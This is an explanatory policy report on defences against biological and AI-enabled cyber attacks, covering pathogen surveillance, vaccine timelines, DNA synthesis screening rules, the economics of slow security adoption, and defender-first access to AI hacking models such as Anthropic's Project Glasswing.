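AI can help with the first check. SecureBio gives frontier models suspicious reads, search tools and instructions for judging the reads, and says this has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. People still have to judge the difficult cases, and what a result means often depends on where the sample came from. Anthrax bacteria in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, are unremarkable because they live in the soil there. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error.

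Even a correct result can be misleading. When wastewater sites detected H5 viruses in 2024, health officials launched costly investigations into possible human infections, but the virus had come from milk processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles. BioWatch, a federal programme that has monitored the air in American cities for biological weapons since 2003, lost the trust of local officials partly because of false positives. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, is now reconsidering how it detects biological threats, according to *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026).

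The Center wants officials to agree in advance how serious each kind of signal is, whom the laboratory should call, and who can order a response. Its model is PulseNet, the American network that matches cases of food poisoning. When PulseNet adopted whole-genome sequencing, it also gave state and local laboratories standard methods, shared data and training. The Center credits this with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year, but the estimate dates from 2016, when the network still relied mostly on an older technique, so it is better evidence for organised follow-up than for sequencing. Food inspectors can respond to a match in an obvious way, by recalling the product. An official who learns of an unfamiliar virus in a city's sewage has no equivalent response, and may have to decide whether to warn the public before anyone has found a patient.

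## Vaccines, protective equipment and DNA synthesis screening

A vaccine is usually the best protection against a new virus, but nobody can design one until someone has identified the virus. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. Twenty-one months later, about half the world's people had still not had a first dose.

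### From a genome to a vaccinated population

| Date | Milestone | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna's design is ready | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Final-stage trials begin | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December 2020 | The UK authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
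| Autumn 2021 | Half the world has had at least one dose | About 660 |
| End of 2022 | A quarter of people in low-income countries have had one | About 1,085 |

Both companies made mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins. The body's cells make the protein and the immune system learns to recognise it. Designing such a vaccine mostly means choosing the protein and writing out its code. The design took two days in 2020 because researchers had spent years studying the same protein in related coronaviruses. HIV shows how much that preparation matters, since scientists have had its genome since 1985 and still have no licensed vaccine.

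Trials took most of the 326 days. In the final stage, researchers give half of the volunteers a placebo and wait until enough people fall ill to compare the two groups. If $n$ volunteers receive the placebo and a share $r$ of them falls ill each month, the time needed to see $K$ cases among them is about

$$t = \frac{K}{n\,r}.$$

Moderna's trial had about 15,000 people in the placebo group. If 0.5% of them fell ill each month, the group would reach 150 cases in two months. If a lockdown cut the rate to 0.1%, it would take ten months, so controlling an outbreak can delay the vaccine against it. US regulators also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their final dose, and the two doses were three or four weeks apart. Together, these requirements add a fixed wait of nearly three months, which is $F$ in the timing model.

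Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine only 23 days after the company's announcement, because regulators had been reviewing the data as it came in. Governments paid companies to make doses during the trials, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and accepted that they might have to throw the doses away.

COVID-19 vaccines were still in short supply in 2021, and rich countries had bought most of them in advance. By the end of that year, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with less than a tenth in low-income countries. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, calls the rollout the fastest vaccine rollout in history but notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Uptake was incomplete even where supply was ample. Every American adult could get a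 free dose from April 2021, but two years later nearly a fifth of the population had not had one.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission for future pandemics. It aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders. CEPI, the international coalition that leads the work on vaccines, has the narrower target of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture by day 100.

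Most of the time saved would come from work done before the outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, so that a new virus in the family would need only a modified version of the prototype. Trial sites and factories would be on standby, and regulators would already have agreed what evidence they needed.

A trial like those of 2020 does not fit into 100 days, because the dosing interval and safety follow-up alone would take more than 80. Regulators would probably have to authorise the first doses for people at high risk based on immune responses and earlier trials of the prototype, and collect the rest of the evidence during use. This seems reasonable for a close relative of a well-studied virus, but it would be much harder to defend for an unfamiliar pathogen, as a deliberately engineered one might well be.

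The clock also starts only when somebody recognises the threat, so the mission doesn't cover any delay in detection. It doesn't cover the time from authorisation to vaccination either. If regulators had authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine on day 100 and the rollout had taken as long as it really did, half the world would have had a dose after about 430 days instead of 660, which is a large improvement but still more than a year.

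Gregory Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from Covid-19. Adding manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems raised the estimate to 11 million. These are modelled results, but they suggest that the later stages deserve much of the money.

Progress on the 100 Days Mission has become less encouraging. In early 2025, *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*, by CEPI's Thomas Collin-Lefebvre, quoted the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat on the mission's "encouraging progress" and its warning that much work remained. A year later, the secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) described global readiness as increasingly fragile and said that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, had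 exposed persistent weaknesses in detection, coordination and access. According to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*, falling investment and reliance on a few funders have put the 100-day target out of reach in many areas. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

The United States made the sharpest cuts. In May 2025 its health department cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many vaccine scientists disputed. CEPI then offered Moderna up to $54 million for a final-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because of opposition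 to immunisation among US officials. In 2020 an mRNA vaccine went from viral genome to first volunteer faster than any other kind. The factories and trained staff needed to make such vaccines are hard to keep ready without regular work.

### Where AI saves time

AI can hardly shorten a design stage that took two days. It could save much more time by producing a vaccine that works against viruses nobody has seen yet, because trials could then take place before an outbreak. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a vaccine developed for this purpose by a University of Cambridge team, which the government calls the first designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses, even after they mutate. Such a vaccine still needs trials to show that it protects people, and protection against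 a virus that doesn't exist yet is hard to test.

AI has also removed some delay from the trials. Pfizer credited a machine-learning tool with saving about a month in 2020 by preparing the data for analysis within a day of the trial reaching the required number of cases. The tool did not shorten the wait for those cases to occur.

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect threats earlier and speed up the development and testing of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million. The companies' share is in computing, credits for using their models, access and technical support, none of which pays for a clinical trial or a factory. The lab's planned work with the British medicines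 regulator may prove just as useful as the funding, since a government can settle rules for AI-designed medicines in advance.

### Respirators, cleaner air and ultraviolet light

Some defences work against almost any airborne pathogen, so nobody has to identify it first. Suppose each infected person would normally infect $R$ others, and that a protective measure covers a share $c$ of encounters and blocks a share $e$ of the infections in them. The number of new infections per case falls to

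$$R\,(1-ce),$$

and the outbreak shrinks if this is below one. When $R$ is 3 and the measure blocks 90%, it has to cover about 74% of encounters. If cleaner air has already cut transmission by 30%, the required coverage falls to 58%.

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. US workplace rules rate a well-fitted half-face respirator as reducing the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales by a factor of at least ten. The benefits in trials have been smaller, largely because people don't wear masks all the time. Lewis Radonovich and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in influenza between American health workers who wore respirators near patients and those who wore surgical masks. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021) increased proper mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42%, and the villages that received surgical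 masks had 11% fewer symptomatic Covid-19 infections. In a deadlier pandemic, people would have a stronger reason to keep their masks on.

Ventilation and filters remove virus from the air of a room. In steady conditions the concentration is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal, so a filter that raises the rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two thirds. The filter gives less protection to two people talking face to face. Jenna Gettings and colleagues (2021) found 39% fewer Covid-19 cases in Georgia primary schools that had improved their ventilation. But the schools chose whether to improve it, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways.

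Far-ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, damages microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) used it to remove 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, and Manuela Buonanno and colleagues (2024) removed more than 99% of an airborne mouse virus in a working laboratory room. Nobody has yet shown nearly as large an effect on human infections. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in its main measure, although total infections were about 12% lower. Residents can still infect each other in rooms without a lamp.

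| | Present coverage | Rough cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Stockpiles for weeks, mostly for health workers | $20–50 for a reusable one | Nobody has to buy or maintain them between emergencies |
| Filters and ventilation | Patchy; US health officials have recommended five air changes an hour since 2023 | A few hundred dollars per room for a portable filter | Owners pay, occupants benefit |
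| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Pilots and early adopters | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per lamp | Few long-term safety data, and ozone that needs ventilation |

The US stockpile held about 12 million respirators when Covid-19 arrived, against an estimated need of 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. By January 2022 it had grown to about 750 million, and the government then gave 400 million of them to the public. The remaining 350 million would supply 50 million essential workers with one a day for a week. Reusable respirators suit a stockpile better because one can last for months with spare filters. Giving each of those workers a reusable respirator at $30 would cost $1.5 billion.

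Filters, lamps and respirators can all be in place before an attack, whereas work on a vaccine for a specific pathogen starts only after the pathogen is detected. A school that installs filters in 2027 has them on the first day of an outbreak in 2030. Filters and lamps protect people even if nobody has noticed the outbreak, but respirators only help if people know to put them on. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary colds and influenza, which gives building owners some reason to pay for it now.

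### What DNA synthesis screening does

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial providers. A provider that screens orders compares the requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If it finds a worrying match, it asks what the DNA is for and can refuse or report the order. IFP considered more than 200 other points of intervention and found none as promising, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. It presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and other defences to spread.

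Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen, and the consortium has put their share of the world's gene-synthesis capacity at about 80%. But it has only a few dozen members, while IFP counts roughly 200 providers, of which a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Some non-members screen too, and some members may screen badly. IFP reports that several tests, most of them unpublished, have found screening across the industry inadequate.

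Cost is now a weaker reason for DNA synthesis providers not to screen orders. Free software can check sequences, and a study cited by IFP found that AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. But even a cheap check brings the provider itself almost no benefit, and competitors can save money by skipping it.

### The law so far

American guidance on DNA synthesis screening was voluntary from 2010 until April 2024, when the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

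The replacement policy took 18 months. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening tools verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

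The new policy is much stronger than self-certification, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

| Place | Rule in late 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal funding, phased in until October 2027 | Bills in both houses of Congress to cover all providers |
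| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | No EU-wide requirement | Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| China | No national policy | None that has been made public |

The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make providers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for a mandatory system (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Support from the companies that would have to comply is unusual, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for the next Congress, which begins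 in January 2027.

Europe is no faster. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt its act in 2027. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, six months after the Commission proposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. One option in Britain is to amend existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand's bill has stalled over an unrelated argument about genetically modified organisms.

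### Why voluntary screening leaves a gap

Better screening at the firms that already screen does nothing about the firms that don't. Suppose a share $c$ of providers screens, each check catches a dangerous order with probability $e$, and a malicious buyer picks providers at random. An order is then refused with probability $s=ce$. If each refusal leads to the buyer's arrest with probability $a$, and the buyer otherwise tries again, the chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

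$$\frac{1-s}{1-s(1-a)}.$$

With no reporting, $a$ is zero and the chance is 100% unless every order is refused. The table sets $a$ at one half. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Providers that screen | Buyer succeeds if checks catch 90% | Buyer succeeds if checks are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 71% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% | 33% |
| 100% | 18% | 0% |

At low coverage, perfecting the checks makes almost no difference. Each additional provider that screens helps more than the last, so slow voluntary growth brings little protection for a long time. Similarly, in IFP's more detailed model, going from 10% to 20% coverage changes almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly after 50 or 60%. IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030.

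*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by the head of a DNA company, argues that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP disagrees. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. This comparison overstates the value of partial coverage. A professional thief steals many cars, so even a small risk each time adds up, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. In IFP's own model, coverage can be far above 2% and still be nearly useless.

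The two positions differ mainly on what the buyer knows. A buyer who could tell which firms don't screen would order from one of them, so screening would not stop that buyer until every firm did it. IFP therefore opposes public lists of firms that screen and prefers national mandates, under which a buyer has to assume that any provider in the country might screen.

American rules can affect some foreign providers without a treaty. The United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Providers that sell only to private customers have no such incentive, and the new policy does not cover those customers.

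## Why organisations adopt protection late

Screening DNA orders is now cheap, but some providers still don't do it because almost all the benefit goes to other people. The same problem delays many other defences. Organisations also wait because they can't see a benefit, fear breaking something or have nobody to do the work. Some of these causes also slow the adoption of ordinary technologies, which researchers have studied since the 1950s.

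### How long new technologies usually take

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the share of American corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed. The curve is

$$Y(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $b$ is the speed of adoption and $a$ sets the starting date. Adoption rises from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in about $4/b$ years.

The start date, speed and final level of hybrid corn adoption all varied with profit, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, but 15% of a 50-bushel harvest is worth more than 15% of a 20-bushel one, and farmers with better land switched faster. Seed companies also bred hybrids for the most profitable regions first. Hybrids made up a tenth of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but reached that share in parts of Alabama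 only after 1948. In the dry western parts of Kansas and Nebraska, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids were not profitable on poor land.

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes that profit explains why farmers began adopting hybrid corn. Hybrids beat the older varieties in nearly every Iowa field trial, but Sutch argues that they had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes early adoption to a publicity campaign by the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Many other farmers switched after the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived unusually well.

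The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by when they adopt an innovation, into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards (the last 16%). Rogers set these percentages by dividing up a bell curve, so they do not predict how long the laggards will take. Laggards matter more in security than in farming, because attackers look for whoever has not installed a patch, whereas a farmer who adopted hybrid corn late mostly lost some of his own harvest.

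*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The paper's 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with a range from 117 years for mechanised spinning, through 6 for the internet, to 2 for 4G mobile networks.

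Newer technologies seem to arrive faster, but part of the trend may come from the method. 4G appeared in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so a country that took 20 years to get it could not be in the sample. The lags also cover only the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not the time it takes to reach most people there.

### The 17-year figure

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) covers 23 studies of how long medical research takes to reach patients, few of them comparable. Three contain the often-quoted figure of 17 years, but it is based on different measurements in each. In one, for example, it is the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

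Only one of the 23 studies followed research all the way into medical practice, and it did so by adding up averages from separate studies of each stage. The total was 17 years, but one stage took anywhere from 6 to 13 years, which makes the range 17 to 23.

Morris and colleagues also point out that some delay is useful, because it gives researchers time to find out whether a treatment is safe and works. Doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it helped.

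People can move much faster than these averages suggest in an emergency. Early in the pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. The first vaccine built on earlier research, but it took less than a year because governments and companies cut out much of the waiting once they agreed that the threat was urgent. For most defences against AI-enabled attacks, the people who would have to install them do not yet agree that the threat is urgent.

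### Harm that falls on others

When a company decides how much to spend on security, it normally counts only its own losses. Suppose a defence costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in would cost the company $2 million, the defence saves it an average of $80,000 a year and isn't worth buying from the company's perspective. If customers and neighbours would lose another $10 million, the total saving averages $480,000 a year, nearly five times the cost of the defence.

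Attacks on one organisation often harm others. Criminals can use a customer's password stolen from one company to enter that customer's accounts elsewhere. The 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline set off panic buying of petrol across the American South.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that companies are rarely liable for most of the harm that attacks on them cause other people. In 2017 attackers took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The company paid at least $380 million in compensation, or roughly $2.60 per person. It also lost its chief executive and rebuilt its security division.

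### When security depends on the weakest member

Organisations that share a network or a supplier also depend on one another's efforts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this with members who each choose an effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit. Member $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system works, so its expected payoff is

$$v_i\,P(F)-c_i x_i,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the system works and $F$ is the combined effort. In the weakest-link case, $F$ is the smallest effort anyone makes, as when attackers can enter a shared network through any member. In the total-effort case, $F$ is the sum, as when several companies all check the same open-source program for flaws.

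In a weakest-link system, where security depends on the least careful member, no member gains by doing more than that one. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level of protection for everyone. In a total-effort system, where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the member with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride.

Suppose that $P=1-e^{-F}$ and that effort costs each member 1 per unit. The table compares the reliability that members choose for themselves with the level that is best for the group.

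| Members | How effort combines | Chosen separately | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital with $v=20$ and a supplier with $v=2$ | Weakest link | 50% | 91% |
| The same two | Total effort | 95% | 95.5% |
| Ten identical firms with $v=2$ | Weakest link | 50% | 50% |
| The same ten | Total effort | 50% | 95% |

Members of a weakest-link system can choose the right level of protection. Ten identical firms will do so if each trusts the others to do the same. But they could also get stuck at a lower level, because no firm gains by improving alone.

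The shortfall appears when members differ, as hospitals and their small suppliers do. In the example, the hospital would gain about seven times as much from the better outcome as the supplier would lose, so it could pay the supplier to improve and still gain overall, but in practice a hospital often can't tell how careful a supplier is. Larger groups are also more likely to include a member for whom security is expensive, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. Dividing a network limits how far an intruder can get, so real networks are seldom pure weakest-link systems.

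Varian shows that a negligence rule works better than making the careless member pay for all damage. Under a negligence rule, courts set a standard of care, and only a member who falls short of it has to pay. If the supplier instead had to compensate the hospital for every failure, the hospital would lose nothing in a break-in and would have no reason to protect itself.

### Benefits that nobody sees

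*Planned Behavior Change*, a guide to Rogers's theory, lists qualities that help an innovation spread, including a clear advantage over what people already have and results that others can observe. Security measures do badly on both because they work by preventing incidents, which leaves no visible result.

A company can't test its defences the way an Iowa farmer could test the two kinds of corn, by planting them in neighbouring fields and comparing them at harvest. If undefended companies have a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year and defended ones have a 1% chance, then after five years 77% of the undefended companies and 95% of the defended ones will have had no serious break-in. Most companies will therefore have the same experience whether or not they paid for protection, and a manager who asks for a larger budget after a quiet year has little evidence to support the request.

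### Updates that break working systems

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on the computers of many large organisations, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It was one of the largest computer failures in history. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

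The file was meant to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. It referred to a 21st piece of input when the program supplied only 20, and CrowdStrike did not catch the mismatch in testing. CrowdStrike sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. Even customers who had chosen to stay a version behind as a precaution received the file.

After a failure like that, an administrator has good reason to let others install an update first. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and waiting for others to try it removes that risk. Waiting then saves $10,000 on average. If each day without the update brings a 0.01% chance of a $5 million attack, waiting costs an average of $500 a day and is worthwhile for up to 20 days. If AI makes the attack ten times as likely, waiting is worthwhile for only two days. A schedule that used to be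 prudent can therefore become reckless as attacks grow more likely.

Fear of blame gives administrators another reason to wait. If an update stops a hospital's computers, everyone knows who installed it, but an administrator who delays a patch usually faces no consequences.

### Purchasing and certification

Many organisations set their budgets once a year, so a need that arises on a random date waits six months on average for the next budget. If the purchase then takes six months and approval of the new system another six, the defence arrives after a year and a half. That is much longer than the time by which open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models in hacking ability.

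Certification causes delays because it usually applies to one version of a product. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, validates particular versions of the encryption software that federal agencies use. Fixing a flaw creates a new version, so an agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired one still waiting for validation.

Organisations sometimes delay protection because they think a rule is stricter than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration has had to correct the belief that manufacturers need its approval to fix security flaws in medical devices. The agency usually doesn't need to review a change made only for security.

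Buyers also depend on how quickly their suppliers fix flaws, as PHP2Shell showed. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, owners of affected industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer's fix, and some never got one. Buyers have the most influence over this before they sign the contract, when security may be a minor consideration.

### Too few people

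Equifax knew from an audit years before its 2017 breach that it had eight serious weaknesses in how it managed patches. The audit recommended automatic patching and a complete list of its computer systems. Equifax set deadlines but missed several important ones. When a critical flaw in the web software Apache Struts became public in March 2017, staff received a warning and patched the systems they knew about within days, but they overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice.

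The company was large and had security staff, but it split responsibility between two executives whose teams communicated badly. It also relied on employees to remember which software ran where, and money alone would not have fixed these problems quickly.

Smaller organisations often have no security staff, and may be unable to hire any after a wave of attacks. Suppose the contractors in a region can overhaul 100 organisations a year, which is more than enough for the 20 that need help in a normal year. If a wave of attacks hits 500, the last of them will wait five years.

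### Waiting for a disaster

A drought made the advantage of hybrid corn obvious. An attack can do the same for security measures, and companies tend to raise security spending sharply after one, when the attackers may already have the data. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014) studied American healthcare organisations and found that voluntary security investment before an attack gave better results than investment afterwards.

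Organisations respond less to other organisations' disasters than to their own. Experian, a direct competitor of Equifax, suffered a similar attack a few years before Equifax did. The 2023 attacks on controllers at American water utilities did not prompt all other utilities to disconnect theirs. Managers can usually find a reason to think their organisation is different, and in most years it does avoid a disaster.

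### Trailing-edge organisations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, written in August 2025, argues that this reasoning will soon fail. The paper is about trailing-edge organisations, which invest little in security and usually spend more only after an attack. Such organisations seem to be common. The paper cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

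Such organisations were fairly safe because few people tried to attack them. Attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a good living legally, and some feared arrest. AI can do much of the skilled work, let novices attack, and remove the habits and reused code that investigators rely on to identify attackers.

Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker, which gives a simple version of the argument. The defender pays $c$ for each unit of effort and gains $v$ if the system works, while the attacker pays $d$ and gains $w$ if it fails. The attacker gives up when

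$$\frac{c}{v}<\frac{d}{w}.$$

If $c/v$ is 0.2 and $d/w$ is 0.5, the attacker stays away. If AI cuts $d$ to a fifth, $d/w$ falls to 0.1 and attacking becomes worthwhile, although the defender has not changed. In the model, the defender must then make its maximum effort, and the attacker still keeps trying.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about cost. In RAND's experiment, an AI agent solved a set of hacking exercises for less than $20, and the PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of organisations in two days. Many of the victims were schools and other educational institutions, which few criminals would have attacked one by one.

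However, attackers still face human limits. The PaperCut attacker rarely took full control of a network, perhaps for lack of attention. The instruction to avoid Russia and some other countries suggests that fear of the local police still restrains some people. AI also did not hide everything, since GreyNoise could reconstruct the campaign.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also predicted a dramatic rise in attacks in the near future. By late 2026, AI-assisted break-ins had become more common, but by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks had recently declined. Attackers may need time to find ways of profiting from so many small victims, or the paper may overestimate how much an average break-in costs.

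Some organisations invest in protection before they suffer damage. After Censys found exposed control screens at American water facilities, owners secured almost all of them within months. General warnings seem to have had less effect on other utilities.

### Why defenders are slow to use AI

Defenders could use AI to fix some of these problems. A tool that tracks every machine on a network might have found the application that Equifax forgot. Other tools can check new code for flaws, write patches or spot an intruder's unusual behaviour. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders have to meet standards that attackers can ignore.

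The clearest reason organisations adopt protection late is that defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker whose tool fails on 90% of 1,000 targets still gets into 100 of them and loses little on the rest. But if a defender's AI patches 1,000 servers and breaks 1% of them, it causes ten outages. Before adopting a tool, defenders therefore need evidence that it is safe on their own systems, and evidence from another company may not be enough because every network is different. Code-checking tools are easier to adopt because most companies write software in the same few languages, so one company's results are more likely to apply to another.

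Defensive tools also need access to sensitive data. To recognise an intruder, an AI system may have to read network records, emails and maps of the organisation's computers, all of which would be valuable to an attacker. A hospital sending these records to an outside AI company has to protect patients' privacy and may need a new contract first, while an attacker who has stolen them can give them to any model immediately.

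Legal uncertainty also delays adoption. If an AI agent wrongly shuts down a factory, the factory's owner, the security contractor and the AI developer may all deny responsibility. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, but a system that can both detect an intruder and stop a pump may not qualify for that exclusion. A cautious utility might limit the tool to sending alerts, which an employee would have to read before any action was taken.

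## Giving defenders access before attackers

An organisation that needs months to adopt a defence can still finish in time if it starts months before attackers do. Defender-first access is meant to provide this head start for AI. A developer initially gives only selected defenders access to a capable new model, so they can use it to find and fix flaws. The developer releases it more widely later, when attackers should have fewer flaws left to exploit.

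### From secret flaws to restricted models

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this choice when they find a flaw and must decide how long to keep it secret. If they publish at once, attackers learn of it before there is a patch. If they wait too long, the vendor has little reason to hurry and somebody else may find the flaw. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the best delay in 2008. They found that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society, so whoever sets the disclosure date should shorten the delay to push vendors to patch sooner. The usual delay is now 90 days.

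As Commey points out, giving defenders access first resembles vulnerability disclosure. Attackers may obtain a similar model before defenders finish deployment, just as someone may rediscover a flaw before the vendor patches it. A deadline can push a vendor to write a patch, but it probably works less well for models, because a hospital that depends on a vendor can do little to speed up deployment.

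In 2025 Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI hacking abilities so that defenders benefit most. Under their scheme, developers promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones by checking users, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. How much access to give also depends on the defender. Keystone defenders, such as large software suppliers, protect many other organisations and can handle a powerful model safely. Hospitals and utilities are just as important but often lack the skills to do so. Other defenders, such as independent researchers, are less critical but can make many others safer. The scheme included a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", with Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members. All three joined the first large trial a year later.

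### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to its new model, Mythos Preview. Many partners had already used it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

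| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models |
| 1 July | Access resumes |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 |
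| 6 October | Security workers can apply for three levels of access |

The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

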